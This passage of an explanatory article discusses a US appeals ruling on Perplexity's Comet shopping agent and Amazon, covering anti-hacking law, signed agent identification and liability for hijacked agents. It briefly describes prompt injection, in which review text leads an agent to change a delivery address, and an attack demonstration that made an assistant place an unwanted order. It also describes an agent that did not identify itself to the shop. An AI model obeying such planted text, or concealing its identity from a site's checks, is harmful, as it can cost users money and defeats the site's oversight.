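The panel wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It considered only what "access" means in the two anti-hacking laws and whether Amazon was likely to win. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, overstates the ruling by telling retailers that they now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". Wilson Sonsini lists other possible claims, including one under copyright law's ban on bypassing technical locks, and federal courts outside the Ninth Circuit do not have to follow its ruling.

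Amazon can also ban agents in its terms of service and enforce the ban as a contract. LinkedIn enforced its user agreement this way in an earlier dispute with the data company hiQ. The company won a CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in the Ninth Circuit, but the trial court later found that it had breached the agreement. Ropes & Gray notes that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

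The decision also depends heavily on where the agent runs. ChatGPT's cloud browser requests pages from OpenAI's computers, so a shop could argue that OpenAI directly accesses the shop's servers. The panel left that question open. Ropes & Gray and Cooley both advise that routing requests through the user's device carries less legal risk. This advice partly conflicts with good security practice, because a remote browser exposes less of the user's computer and accounts.

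### The security case for recognising agents, and the case against

Amazon argued that Comet posed security risks and hid that it was an agent. A shop can't apply special checks to an agent that it can't tell apart from the customer. If the shop had recognised Maria's agent, it could have asked for a code from her phone before letting the agent change the email address on her account. It could also have delayed dispatch or refused to show the agent certain pages.

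Cooley reports that the panel found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. Zenity presented its Amazon attack the next day. That demonstration supports Amazon's argument that agents can order goods their users don't want, but Zenity used Atlas rather than Comet, and Amazon's own assistant placed the order.

Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" in its store, The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports. If Amazon could recognise agents, it could block competitors of its own assistant and call the block a security measure, and customers could not easily check whether that was true. The panel had some sympathy with this concern and said an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

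Both arguments are sound. A rule could require agents to identify themselves and let shops refuse them only for genuine security reasons, but someone would have to decide which reasons are genuine. The ruling does not create such a rule, and the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would not force shops to accept agents.

### How an agent can prove what it is

The label that Perplexity declined to add was a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to each website. Any program can send any string, so an attacker's software could also send a trusted agent's string.

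A digital signature is much harder to fake. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare worked with it on the project. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describe the basic check:

1. The agent's operator holds a secret key and makes the matching public key available to shops.
2. When the agent sends a request to a shop, its software uses the secret key to create a signature from details of that request.
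3. The shop's software reconstructs the signed text from the request it received.
4. It then checks the signature with the public key. If someone has altered the signed details or used a different key, the check fails.

Each signature works at only one shop and for a limited time, so a thief who copies it can't use it elsewhere. Further signatures can link the agent to an existing customer and to payment details. Unlike these signatures, the payment mandates described earlier record what the user approved.

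A valid signature identifies the agent that sent a request but doesn't show why the agent sent it. If text in a review leads the agent to change a delivery address, the agent signs that request with the same key it uses for every other request, so the shop can't detect the hijack from the signature. The shop can still use signatures to decide when to apply stricter checks, and investigators can use them as a record that an agent was involved. That record could matter to a victim whose bank has assumed that the customer clicked the button.

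Signing also works only for agents that cooperate. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* points out that shops built their tools to keep bots out, and those tools don't yet distinguish shopping agents from other bots. Banks have a similar difficulty. FBT Gibbons explains that banks' checks look for signs of a person, such as typing rhythm, and may require a texted code when a request comes from a data centre. An agent in the user's own browser has the user's device and internet address, so it is less likely to trigger that requirement. In the United States, Mastercard is testing a score that estimates how likely an agent is to have started a payment, which might help with agents that don't identify themselves.

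Signed requests would also give more power to whoever decides which agents to trust. Visa's October rules allow it to disqualify an agent provider. This is useful if the provider ignores security flaws, but a small developer or an open-source project may find it hard to get approved.

### Whether the ruling affects liability after a hijack

The Ninth Circuit did not decide who pays when an attacker hijacks an agent. In that case, Comet was doing what its users had asked, and the panel expressly left open tort claims, such as negligence.

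Under Regulation E, liability for a transfer depends on authority to make it, not on access to a computer. The holding that the user "accesses" Amazon therefore doesn't establish that the user made the payment, though a bank might argue that it does. A person can enter a shop's website without agreeing to buy a tablet.

A user might also cite the ruling in a dispute with a bank. If an agent is only a tool, it doesn't much resemble a relative who borrows a card and overspends, and the attacker looks more like the person who initiated the payment. But courts interpret each statute's terms separately, so a definition from the CFAA would carry limited weight in that dispute.
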